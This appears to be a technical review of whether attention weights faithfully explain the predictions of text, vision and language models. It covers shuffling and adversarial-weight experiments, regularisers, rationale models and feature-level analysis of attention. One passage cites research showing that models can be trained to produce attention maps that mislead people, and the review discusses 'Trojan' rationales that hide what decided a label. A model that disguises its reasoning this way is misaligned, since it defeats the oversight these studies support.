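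Far fewer alternatives remain if the same parameters must give matching predictions on every input. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) studies idealised networks that consist only of attention layers with one head each. Konda proves that, outside some exceptional cases, such a network's outputs over all inputs determine the matrix that produces the scores in each layer. Two of these networks that compute attention differently must therefore disagree on some input, even if they agree on the text being explained. One exception is a layer that makes all the token vectors equal, because the attention weights in later layers then have no effect. If the vectors are only nearly equal, the outputs differ, but perhaps too little to measure. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary transformers, which also have feed-forward networks and several heads per layer.

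### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested how much the attention weights affect the output of the trained text models from the last section. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had originally received a large weight. In one negative film review, the heat map highlighted "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

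They then searched for an alternative attention distribution as far from the original as possible. They measured the distance between the weights $\alpha$ and $\tilde\alpha$ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \tilde\alpha_t \ln\frac{\tilde\alpha_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \tilde\alpha_t}{2}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both. In the toy classifier, the farthest alternative with exactly the same prediction is the one that gives "film" no weight, at a divergence of 0.16.

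For each text, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to find the weights furthest from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In many texts, the distance was close to the maximum of 0.69. For the review above, the optimiser found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave essentially the same output. Jain and Wallace argue that these two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so it is misleading to present either heat map as the reason for it.

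The hospital notes on diabetes were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternative weights close to the original ones. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes are almost enough to determine the diagnosis. In notes without diabetes, the weights could be changed freely with little effect on the output, perhaps because no word in such a note is decisive.

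#### What a single hidden state already contains

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why shuffling often has so little effect. The last layer of these models is linear, so the score for a text is the weighted average of the scores that its hidden states would get on their own:

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t + b).$$

If the recurrent encoder has copied the evidence to every position, each hidden state alone would give a similar score, and the attention weights hardly matter. Tutek and Šnajder calculated the probability that the model would assign to its prediction from each hidden state alone, and averaged it over positions in correctly classified texts. They also measured how much the F1 score fell when they replaced a trained model's attention weights with equal or shuffled ones.

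| Dataset | Probability from one hidden state | F1, trained weights | Loss with equal weights | Loss with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business or world news | 0.887 | 0.959 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.811 | 0.909 | 0.098 | 0.141 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.712 | 0.842 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.625 | 0.883 | 0.100 | 0.134 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.568 | 0.924 | 0.216 | 0.224 |

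In the news articles, a typical hidden state is nearly enough to make the prediction, so it matters little which ones the model averages. In the anemia notes, a typical hidden state predicts little better than chance, and shuffling the weights makes the predictions much worse. The hockey and baseball posts fit this pattern less well, because they lose more performance than we would expect from the first column. On the diabetes notes, every change to the weights reduced F1 to zero, so the model no longer correctly identified any patient with diabetes.

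This probably explains the example of "was" and "waste". The hidden state at "was" may contain information about "waste" from elsewhere in the review, so the model can reach the same prediction from either position. If so, the alternative heat map is misleading because it labels a hidden state with the wrong word.

### Different weights and unfaithful weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but object to the experiments with alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the weights, and the rest of the model learned to work with them. Jain and Wallace replaced these weights with new ones chosen separately for each text, so they never produced a model that would itself attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide one explanation even if others are possible. They find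 it unsurprising that other weights give the same score when a model reduces 179 weights to a single score.

The argument depends on the difference between weights that are not unique and weights that are not faithful. Suppose a review contains three complaints, each of which is enough for a prediction of "negative". Moving the weight from one complaint to another doesn't change the prediction, but both heat maps point to evidence that the model can use. Now suppose that all the hidden states in a review are equal. Moving the weight still doesn't change the prediction, but no heat map identifies anything the prediction depended on. The weights are not unique in either review, but reading the largest weight as the reason for the prediction is a mistake only in the review with equal hidden states.

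Searching for the most distant alternative weights can't distinguish these cases, because it succeeds in both. Shuffling the weights is more informative, because its effect depends on the case. If the rest of the review is neutral, most shuffles move weight away from the complaints and weaken the prediction, whereas if the hidden states are equal, no shuffle changes it. The small effects of shuffling are therefore better evidence against using attention weights as explanations than the large divergences found by searching.

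Even when only one set of attention weights can produce a head's output, those weights can misrepresent how important each token is. With up to 64 tokens, the output of a BERT head normally determines its weights, but a large weight can still multiply a very short value vector, or a hidden state that mostly contains information from other words.

Jain and Wallace found that different attention weights could give the same output, but only for one text at a time and using weights that the model had not computed. Later summaries sometimes claim more. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites their experiments as establishing that several attention patterns can carry out the same computation. Sarpong and Commey are closer when they write that the output doesn't uniquely identify the attention.

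Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. They used six of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets and the same kind of recurrent model, a bidirectional LSTM.

### Training with equal weights

If a model does just as well without learned attention, its attention weights may not be worth interpreting. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models that always weighted all hidden states equally. The table gives F1 scores.

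| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |

Learned attention barely improved performance on the news articles and the sports posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped both datasets, arguing that alternative weights prove little when the model doesn't need attention. That is fair if the question is whether attention can ever explain a prediction. But someone who already has a news classifier with heat maps still has a problem, because the test confirms that those heat maps may highlight words arbitrarily.

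A good result from training with equal weights shows that the task doesn't require attention, but a model that learned its own weights can still depend on them. On IMDb, a model that trains with equal weights loses 0.023, but when Tutek and Šnajder gave equal weights to a model that had already learned its own, it lost 0.100. The contrast is greater for diabetes, where a model that trains with equal weights reaches an F1 of 0.706, but replacing the weights after training reduces F1 to zero.

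### Training with different random seeds

Training starts from random parameters, so two copies of the same model can end up with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much variation is normal. On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly stable. For notes without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied a lot between seeds, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there are less remarkable.

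This is a useful baseline, but normal variation can still be a problem for the user. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained ten copies of each model on similar datasets. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between copies. In one example, two sentiment classifiers made the same correct prediction with high confidence but attended to completely different words. The heat map of one trained model is therefore not a reliable guide to which words signal diabetes in general.

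However, this variation doesn't show that the weights are unfaithful. Gradients and LIME explanations also changed from seed to seed. A gradient is an exact property of one particular model, so at least part of the variation must come from real differences between the models. Two attention maps can likewise differ because their models rely on different words, and each map could accurately describe its own model.

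### Training an adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter next built what they thought Jain and Wallace's argument required, a complete model that computes very different weights and makes the same predictions. They call this model the adversary. A single set of parameters has to work for all texts, so the adversary can't choose its weights freely for each one. For each text, training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

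where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. TVD is the difference between their predicted probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their attention weights are, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making them different.

The table gives the adversary with the best F1 score among those with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least 0.4.

| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, adversary | Average difference in output | Divergence of weights |
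|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These results support Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests. On IMDb, the adversary's weights clearly differ from the original's, and its F1 score is at least as good. With a larger $\lambda$, the weights can move much further than in the table. The divergence on IMDb reaches 0.691, almost the maximum, and F1 is still 0.888. The diabetes model is again more constrained, with F1 falling to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646.

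Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that, for the same change in output, the adversary's weights stay closer to the original weights than those from Jain and Wallace's search do. In one IMDb review, the earlier search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the adversary spread it over several. They conclude that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but less easy than choosing new weights for each text makes it seem.

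Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this comparison reveals much. The adversary learns to imitate the original model's outputs, including its mistakes, instead of learning from the correct labels. They argue that this pushes the adversary towards the same patterns in the data and therefore towards similar attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter set $\lambda$ to zero, so that the adversary only had to imitate the outputs, its average divergence was just 0.04 to 0.10, which fits this objection. If the objection is right, models that learn from the labels could differ more than the test suggests.

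Tutek and Šnajder also point out that a large divergence is hard to interpret unless we know which words are relevant. The adversary's weights may highlight other good evidence, such as another complaint in the same review, or irrelevant words. They leave human readers to decide which words are relevant, and this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

An adversary that highlights irrelevant words would show that accurate predictions don't guarantee a particular heat map. It would not show that the original model's weights are unfaithful, because it is a different model with different hidden states. The lack of a guarantee matters when someone has a reason to hide what a model uses. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that it is possible to train models to produce attention maps that mislead people.

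### Giving the weights to a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the adversary's weights are as informative about the words as the original ones. They gave both sets to a simpler network that processes each word separately and can't pass information between positions. In both training and testing, this network averages the processed words using the supplied weights. They compared four sets of weights by the network's F1 score.

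| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network performed better with the original model's weights than with the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights gave much worse results on three of the four datasets, and on SST and IMDb they did worse than equal weights. This IMDb adversary has a divergence of 0.615, higher than that of the one in the previous table. Its F1 score is 0.905, so it classifies reviews as well as the original, yet its weights impair a network that processes each word on its own.

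The recurrent encoder probably makes this possible, because the adversary can attend to an uninformative word whose hidden state contains evidence from other words. The simpler network receives only the word itself. Anemia is the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to a few indicative words that are hard to avoid. The adversary's weights also diverged less from the original weights on Anemia (0.576).

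This is the best evidence in the reply that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. They tend to fall on words that help with the task, which is encouraging for anyone who reads them as a heat map. But a word can help with the task without being one that the original model relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that the weights capture a kind of importance that doesn't depend on the model, whereas a faithful explanation has to be about a particular model.

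The weights may also carry information other than each word's importance. The recurrent model processes the whole review before it computes them. If it tends to give more weight to praise when it is about to predict "positive" and to complaints when it is about to predict "negative", the simpler network can predict the label by copying that decision from the weights. On SST, the original weights improved on equal weights by only 0.012.

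### Attention in models that match brackets

Jain and Wallace's dispute with Wiegreffe and Pinter is mainly about recurrent models. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers on Dyck languages, whose structure we know exactly. A Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" belongs to it and "([)]" does not. To predict which type of closing bracket can come next, a model needs to know the last unmatched opening bracket. A heat map with all the attention weight on that bracket would look like a perfect explanation.

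Wen, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not have the expected attention pattern. To compare models from 40 random seeds, they added up the squared differences between the models' attention weights on the same sequence. The average was 2.20 for models given position information and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random attention patterns. Models with equal attention weights also had over 99% accuracy.

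Their theory explains why so many patterns work. A matched pair such as "()" should have no effect on later predictions. For a simplified class of two-layer transformers, they proved that a model that predicts optimally at every length must make the two brackets cancel out:

$$e^{s_1} v_1 + e^{s_2} v_2 = 0,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the attention scores of the opening and closing brackets and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their value vectors, after the model has subtracted each vector's mean. This condition relates the weights to the value vectors but doesn't require the model to attend to any particular bracket. A matched pair can even have most of the attention and contribute nothing, since a large weight on one bracket cancels a large weight on the other.

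These are tiny models trained on an artificial language, and their accuracy fell on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not fully learned the rule. The average difference between seeds also depended on the model's design, falling to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth. As with the text classifiers trained from different seeds, each transformer's weights might be faithful to its own way of solving the task. But the models with equal weights show that high accuracy on a task with a clear structure is not evidence that a model's attention weights follow that structure.

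## When do attention weights track what a model uses?

The diabetes classifier in the last section stopped working when researchers changed its attention weights, but transformers could match brackets with many different attention patterns. Weights tend to be more informative about what a model uses when the hidden states differ from one another, when the model does worse without learned weights, and when training keeps each hidden state close to its own word. The first attempts to create these conditions, in 2020 and 2021, mostly dealt with recurrent text classifiers, which transformers have since largely replaced.

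### Hidden states that differ

If all the hidden states are nearly the same, it hardly matters how the model weights them. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity by the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all $n$ states, which they call conicity:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t .$$

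Conicity is 1 when all the states point the same way. For $n$ perpendicular states of equal length, it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.2 for a text of 25 words. In ordinary LSTMs, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. One changes the LSTM so that each new state $\hat h_t$ loses the part that points along the sum $s_t$ of the earlier states:

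$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t \cdot s_t}{s_t \cdot s_t}\, s_t .$$

The second remedy keeps the ordinary LSTM and adds $\lambda$ times the conicity to the training loss, which penalizes similar states. The table shows the effect of this remedy. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients.

| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
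| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.8% → 80.0% | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.53 → 0.06 | 95.6% → 95.4% | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.59 → 0.04 | 78.7% → 78.4% | 0.19 → 0.58 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2% → 77.0% | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1% → 58.2% | 0.58 → 0.75 |

The attention weights agreed more closely with gradients on every dataset except SNLI, usually with little loss of accuracy. Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially. Mohankumar and colleagues also removed hidden states in order of attention weight, as Serrano and Smith had done, and the predicted class changed after far fewer removals than in ordinary LSTMs. The exceptions were paraphrase detection, where the model needs most of the sentence anyway, and question answering, where the ordinary model already attended to the answer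 words.

Decisions change faster partly because there is less redundancy, which would speed up the changes in any order of removal. A separate test, which used a second network to find a short set of words that was enough for the prediction, gives more direct evidence. On SST, these words received 35% of the attention in the ordinary model and 62% in the modified one, although the set was shorter. On Amazon reviews, their share of the attention rose only from 35% to 40% while the set grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the average selected word received less attention relative to the other words than before.

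The modified model also put less attention on punctuation, whose share on Yelp fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Human judges preferred the new heat maps for 72% of the Yelp reviews they saw, but this is evidence that the maps look plausible to people, not that they show what the model uses.

Low conicity doesn't guarantee that the weights matter, because the states may differ only in ways that the last layer ignores. The weights can also matter when conicity is high. For example, if the states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the last layer uses only the second entry, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 changes the sign of the output, even though the states are almost parallel. Even perpendicular states can each contain information from several words, so when the remedy does make the weights matter, it doesn't ensure that each weight reflects the importance of that position's word alone.

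### A model that needs its attention weights

How much a model's performance depends on its learned attention weights varies with the encoder as well as the task. Tutek and Šnajder replaced the learned weights with equal ones in LSTMs of different depths. On IMDb, this lowered F1 by 0.100 with one layer, 0.031 with two and 0.012 with three, while F1 with the learned weights stayed at about 0.88. They call these results preliminary. A likely reason for the trend is that deeper encoders spread the evidence more evenly over the positions, so it matters less how attention weights them.

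The starting values of the parameters can matter too. With the software's default starting values, scaled dot-product attention always ended up with equal weights, and no change to the weights affected F1. Larger starting values for the query solved the problem. A quick first test of a heat map is therefore to check whether the trained model performs worse when its attention weights are made equal. Even if it does, the weights may still be misleading about individual words.

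### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

A text classifier has to get only the label right, so nothing in its training requires the hidden state at "dull" to represent "dull". Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways to change this. The simplest attach the word's original vector $e_t$ to the hidden state or add it to the state. Another, called tying, adds a penalty for the distance between the two,

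$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last hides 15% of the words at random and trains the encoder to predict them from the rest, alongside the classification task.

The table shows how much F1 falls when the trained weights are shuffled. Before shuffling, none of these changes had lowered F1 by more than 0.014.

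| Dataset | Ordinary model | Word vector attached | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.180 | 0.156 |
| Business or world news | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.146 | 0.066 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.433 | 0.265 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.432 | 0.660 |

Attaching the word's vector made little difference on three of the four datasets. The hidden state then contains its own word, but it can still contain the rest of the text. Adding the vector to the state gave similar F1 results and had the same problem. On the news articles, adding preserved more information about each word than tying did, but a single hidden state still gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.822, compared with 0.887 in the ordinary model and 0.615 with tying. So the hidden state has to contain less about the other words,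 as well as keeping the information about its own.

These experiments show that the predictions depend more on the weights, which makes it harder to find a very different heat map with the same output. The word with the largest weight may still not have the largest effect. Tutek and Šnajder recommend the training objectives to anyone who wants to interpret attention weights, but they don't consider the objectives sufficient, since a single bad explanation can have serious consequences.

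### A separate score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and gave every word in the vocabulary a learned score $s$ that is the same in every text. The classifier then uses

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i} h_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the word at position $i$. In the simplest version, the model learns one number per word, multiplies the word's original vector by it and adds up the entries to get $s$. Other versions learn a number for each entry or pass the scaled vector through a small convolutional network.

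The scores create a new problem for anyone who reads only the attention weights. If "was" has a weight of 0.6 and a score of 0.1, while "dull" has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 2, then the hidden state at "was" is multiplied by 0.06 in the sum and the one at "dull" by 0.6. A heat map of the weights ranks "was" first, although the multiplier for "dull" is ten times as large.

The results fit this concern. Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the text itself and averaged the results over five datasets and five encoders, including BERT. The table covers additive attention with the simplest version of the scores.

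| | Ranking by weight | Ranking by weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by deleting the top word, without scores | 8.4% | 11.7% |
| The same, with scores | 7.3% | 14.0% |
| Share of words deleted before the prediction changes, without scores | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| The same, with scores | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Adding the scores made the word with the largest attention weight slightly less likely to change the prediction. The scores were more useful when the ranking also used gradients, which take the scores into account. The claim in the paper's title, that attention-based explanations become more faithful, is true mainly of explanations that combine attention with gradients.

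Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that, in 40 of 50 comparisons, their best ranking needed fewer deletions than rankings from three other methods (deleting words one at a time, integrated gradients, and input times gradient). But they applied those three methods to models without the scores. The scores usually improved the other methods too, so part of the advantage comes from the changed model.

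### Masking the most and least attended variables

More recent work still uses removal tests to defend attention weights. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, built a model that forecasts measurements taken at irregular times, such as the blood tests of patients in intensive care. For each measurement it forecasts, the model spreads attention over all the variables twice, once for their latest values and once for their recent rates of change.

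To test the weights, Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three largest to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and recorded the change in the squared error. They then did the same with the three smallest. On a dataset with 37 variables, masking the top three raised the error by 0.0417, about 18 times the model's usual error of 0.0023. Masking the bottom three lowered it by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

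The large gap supports a coarse ranking, in which the top three variables matter more to the forecasts than the bottom three. The test provides no evidence about the order within either group or about the 31 variables in between, because reordering the variables within any of these groups would give the same two results. The top three might also matter only in combination, which masking them all at once can't reveal.

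The near-zero result for the bottom three is also unsurprising, because these variables had the smallest weights in the average. A more demanding comparison would mask three variables at random, or three from the middle of the ranking. Rescaling the remaining weights may cause part of the damage from masking the top three. In one patient with very high lactate, the top three variables had 50% of the weight, so masking them would double all the other weights and produce an average unlike those the model normally uses.

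For the same patient, the attention weights omit the largest part of the forecast, which comes directly from the last lactate measurement. The model starts from that measurement, 16.96, and adds a correction from each attention branch, here 4.13 and 0.24. The resulting forecast is 21.33, close to the true value of 22.42. Because the starting value does not pass through attention, bicarbonate has the highest weight at 0.22 and lactate the second highest at 0.17, even though the last lactate value supplies 80% of the forecast.

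The weights also don't depend on the measured values. The model computes them from which variable it is forecasting, which variables have been measured and how long ago. Joshi and Hauskrecht explain this patient's weights by the physiology of high lactate, but a patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would have exactly the same weights. The weights can reflect which variables are generally useful after a certain delay, but not which abnormal result drove this forecast.

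### Training heat maps with segmentation masks

*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains image classifiers to attend to the object in the picture. In this paper, "attention" means a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that combines a network's internal features with gradients for the correct class. Because these maps are not softmax weights, the results don't validate attention weights as this report defines them, but the paper's training and testing methods could apply to attention weights too.

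The training data include segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the object. Let $H_{\text{in}}$ be the average heat inside the mask and $H_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it. Training minimises

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\,(H_{\text{out}} - H_{\text{in}}),$$

averaged over the images, which rewards heat on the object and penalises heat on the background. With one network and a dataset of cats and dogs, the overlap between heat map and mask rose from 10.8% with ordinary training to 67.2%.

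The training rewards that overlap, and the overlap shows only that the map looks right. To test whether the map reflects what the model uses, Hundal and colleagues removed pixels in order from the hottest to the coolest and tracked the model's confidence. They also started from a blank image and inserted the pixels in the same order. With a good map, confidence falls quickly in the first test and rises quickly in the second. They measured the area under each curve and averaged the results over six networks and three datasets.

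| CAMAL compared with | Area when removing pixels (lower is better) | Area when inserting pixels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Training guided by CLIP | 39% lower | 35.3% higher |
| Ordinary training | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher |

The paper's headline figure of over 35% comes from the first row. CLIP is a model trained on images and captions, and Hundal and colleagues found that the regions it highlights are often incomplete or wrong. The two rows imply that CLIP's guidance made the maps worse than ordinary training did, so the second row is the better estimate of how much the masks help.

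A model that loses confidence easily would do well on removal but poorly on insertion, so improvement on both is better evidence than improvement on one. Such a result supports how the maps rank large areas of the picture, but it doesn't validate the values they give individual pixels or show whether the model needs an ear and a nose together to recognise a breed.

### Heat maps that resist attacks

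In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed a way to make vision transformers "faithful". Their method adds random noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to the transformer. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce the results and examined the definition of faithfulness behind them.

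By that definition, a small change to the image must leave most of the $k$ highest-ranked regions in place and barely change the prediction. A heat map that always highlights the centre of the picture meets the first requirement, whichever regions the model uses. Kurek and colleagues write that they would rather call such a model robust.

In their main test, they altered images slightly to mislead the model, then compared its heat maps with the outlines of the objects. The table gives the share of pixels that the maps correctly assign to object or background for two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT. Transformer attribution is the method by Chefer and colleagues that combines relevance propagation with gradients.

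| Heat map | ViT | ViT with denoising | DeiT | DeiT with denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Attention rollout | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Denoising improved the maps from transformer attribution in both models but made raw attention worse in DeiT. The improved maps match the object's outline more closely, but the model may not use that outline. A second test, which is closer to a test of faithfulness, removed pixels in order of relevance and measured classification accuracy. Kurek and colleagues ran it on a sample of 4,000 images and found the same general trends as the original study.

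The replicators could not verify two of the theorems as stated and proved revised versions instead. Denoising also increased the running time more than tenfold in some cases. The replication supports the claim that the method makes some heat maps more stable under attack, but stability is a different property from faithfulness.

### Models that select inputs before predicting

The most direct way to ensure that a model doesn't use an input is to withhold it. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) introduced a text model in which a selector keeps or drops each word and a predictor receives only the kept words, called a rationale. Training favours short rationales that give nearly the same prediction as the full text.

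If the selector drops "dull" before the predictor's encoder runs, none of the predictor's hidden states are computed from that word. An attention weight of zero doesn't guarantee that a word goes unused, because in a recurrent classifier the word can still affect the output through its neighbours' hidden states.

The choice to keep or drop a word has no gradient, so it is difficult to train the selector and the predictor together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that the usual solution, sampling selections and rewarding the good ones, can give erratic results because there are so many possible selections. DeYoung and colleagues describe pipelines that first train the selector on labelled rationales, then train a separate predictor on the words it selects.

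But the selector still reads the whole text, and nothing explains its choices. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an extreme example in which a classifier inside the selector decides the label. The selector then keeps the first word if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the predictor can get the label by counting the words. For "film was dull", the rationale would be "film was". It is short, sufficient and the only text the predictor receives, but it doesn't contain the word that decided the label.

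Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases "Trojan explanations". *This Reads Like That* (2023) describes their alternative, in which the model first classifies the full text and then adds words to a rationale until the rationale alone gives the same prediction. This prevents the selector from determining the label in advance. It also loses the original guarantee, because the prediction now comes from the full text and may depend on words outside the rationale.

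Selection also doesn't show how the predictor uses the words it receives. For example, the rationale "not dull" includes both words that matter but doesn't explain how they interact.

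## What do attention weights show in large language models?

Most of the text classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one attention distribution per text, so each word got a single weight. A large language model has hundreds of attention heads, and each head computes a new distribution for every token the model generates. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so it gives each token of the question 102,400 weights while writing a 100-token answer. Anyone who wants a single importance score for each token has to choose how to combine these weights.

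Attention heads in the same model can give large weights to different words. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, the model Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on a football game and listed a kicker's three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave large weights to those three numbers in the report, but two heads in other layers gave large weights to words that seem unrelated. The average weight over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

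The weights are also less convenient to get than they were in 2019. Fast attention implementations don't store them, so anyone who wants them has to recompute them from the hidden states.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

Each head has two parts. The query-key part sets the weights, which determine the positions the head takes information from. The value-output part determines what information it moves. For a head that updates position $i$ with information from position $j$, let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the hidden states there. The attention score before the softmax, and the vector that position $j$ contributes, are

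$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j ,$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values, and $W_O$ is the matrix that transforms the head's output.

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ comes from the query-key part alone, so it doesn't describe what the head moves. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", meaning "big". A limited group of heads carries information from the word for "small" and turns it into information about largeness. A head that copied "small" could have the same attention weights, but it would favour the wrong answer.

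### Scores as sums over pairs of features

Researchers often describe a hidden state as a sum of internal features. An internal feature is a direction in the hidden state that represents some property, such as "this is the name of a country", whereas "feature" has so far meant an input to the model. To find internal features, researchers usually train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of directions.

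Suppose the state at position $i$ is $\sum_m a_m f_m$ and the state at position $j$ is $\sum_n b_n f_n$, where the $f$ are internal features and $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each is present. Multiplying out the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_m\sum_n a_m b_n\,(W_Q f_m)\cdot(W_K f_n) + \text{other terms}.$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out this sum and the other terms, which come from constants in the network. There is also a remainder because the autoencoder never rebuilds the hidden state perfectly. Each term in the double sum is a product, so it contributes only if one feature is present at the first position and the other at the second.

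Consider a head whose score depends on whether a colour fits a fruit:

| | Banana | Cherry |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2 | −2 |
| Red | −2 | 2 |

The average score is zero for each colour and for each fruit, so neither has a main effect, as with the product $x_1x_2$ earlier. The attention weight on "banana" results from an interaction, but a heat map displays it as a property of "banana". The total score also doesn't show how much each pair of features contributed, since a score of 2 can come from one pair or from two pairs that contribute 5 and −3.

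Because of the softmax, the weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions.

Some researchers try to recover the parts of the score. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match a query in one chosen property with keys that don't, while keeping the other properties the same. With $q$ for the query and $k$ for the key, they compute

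$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}].$$

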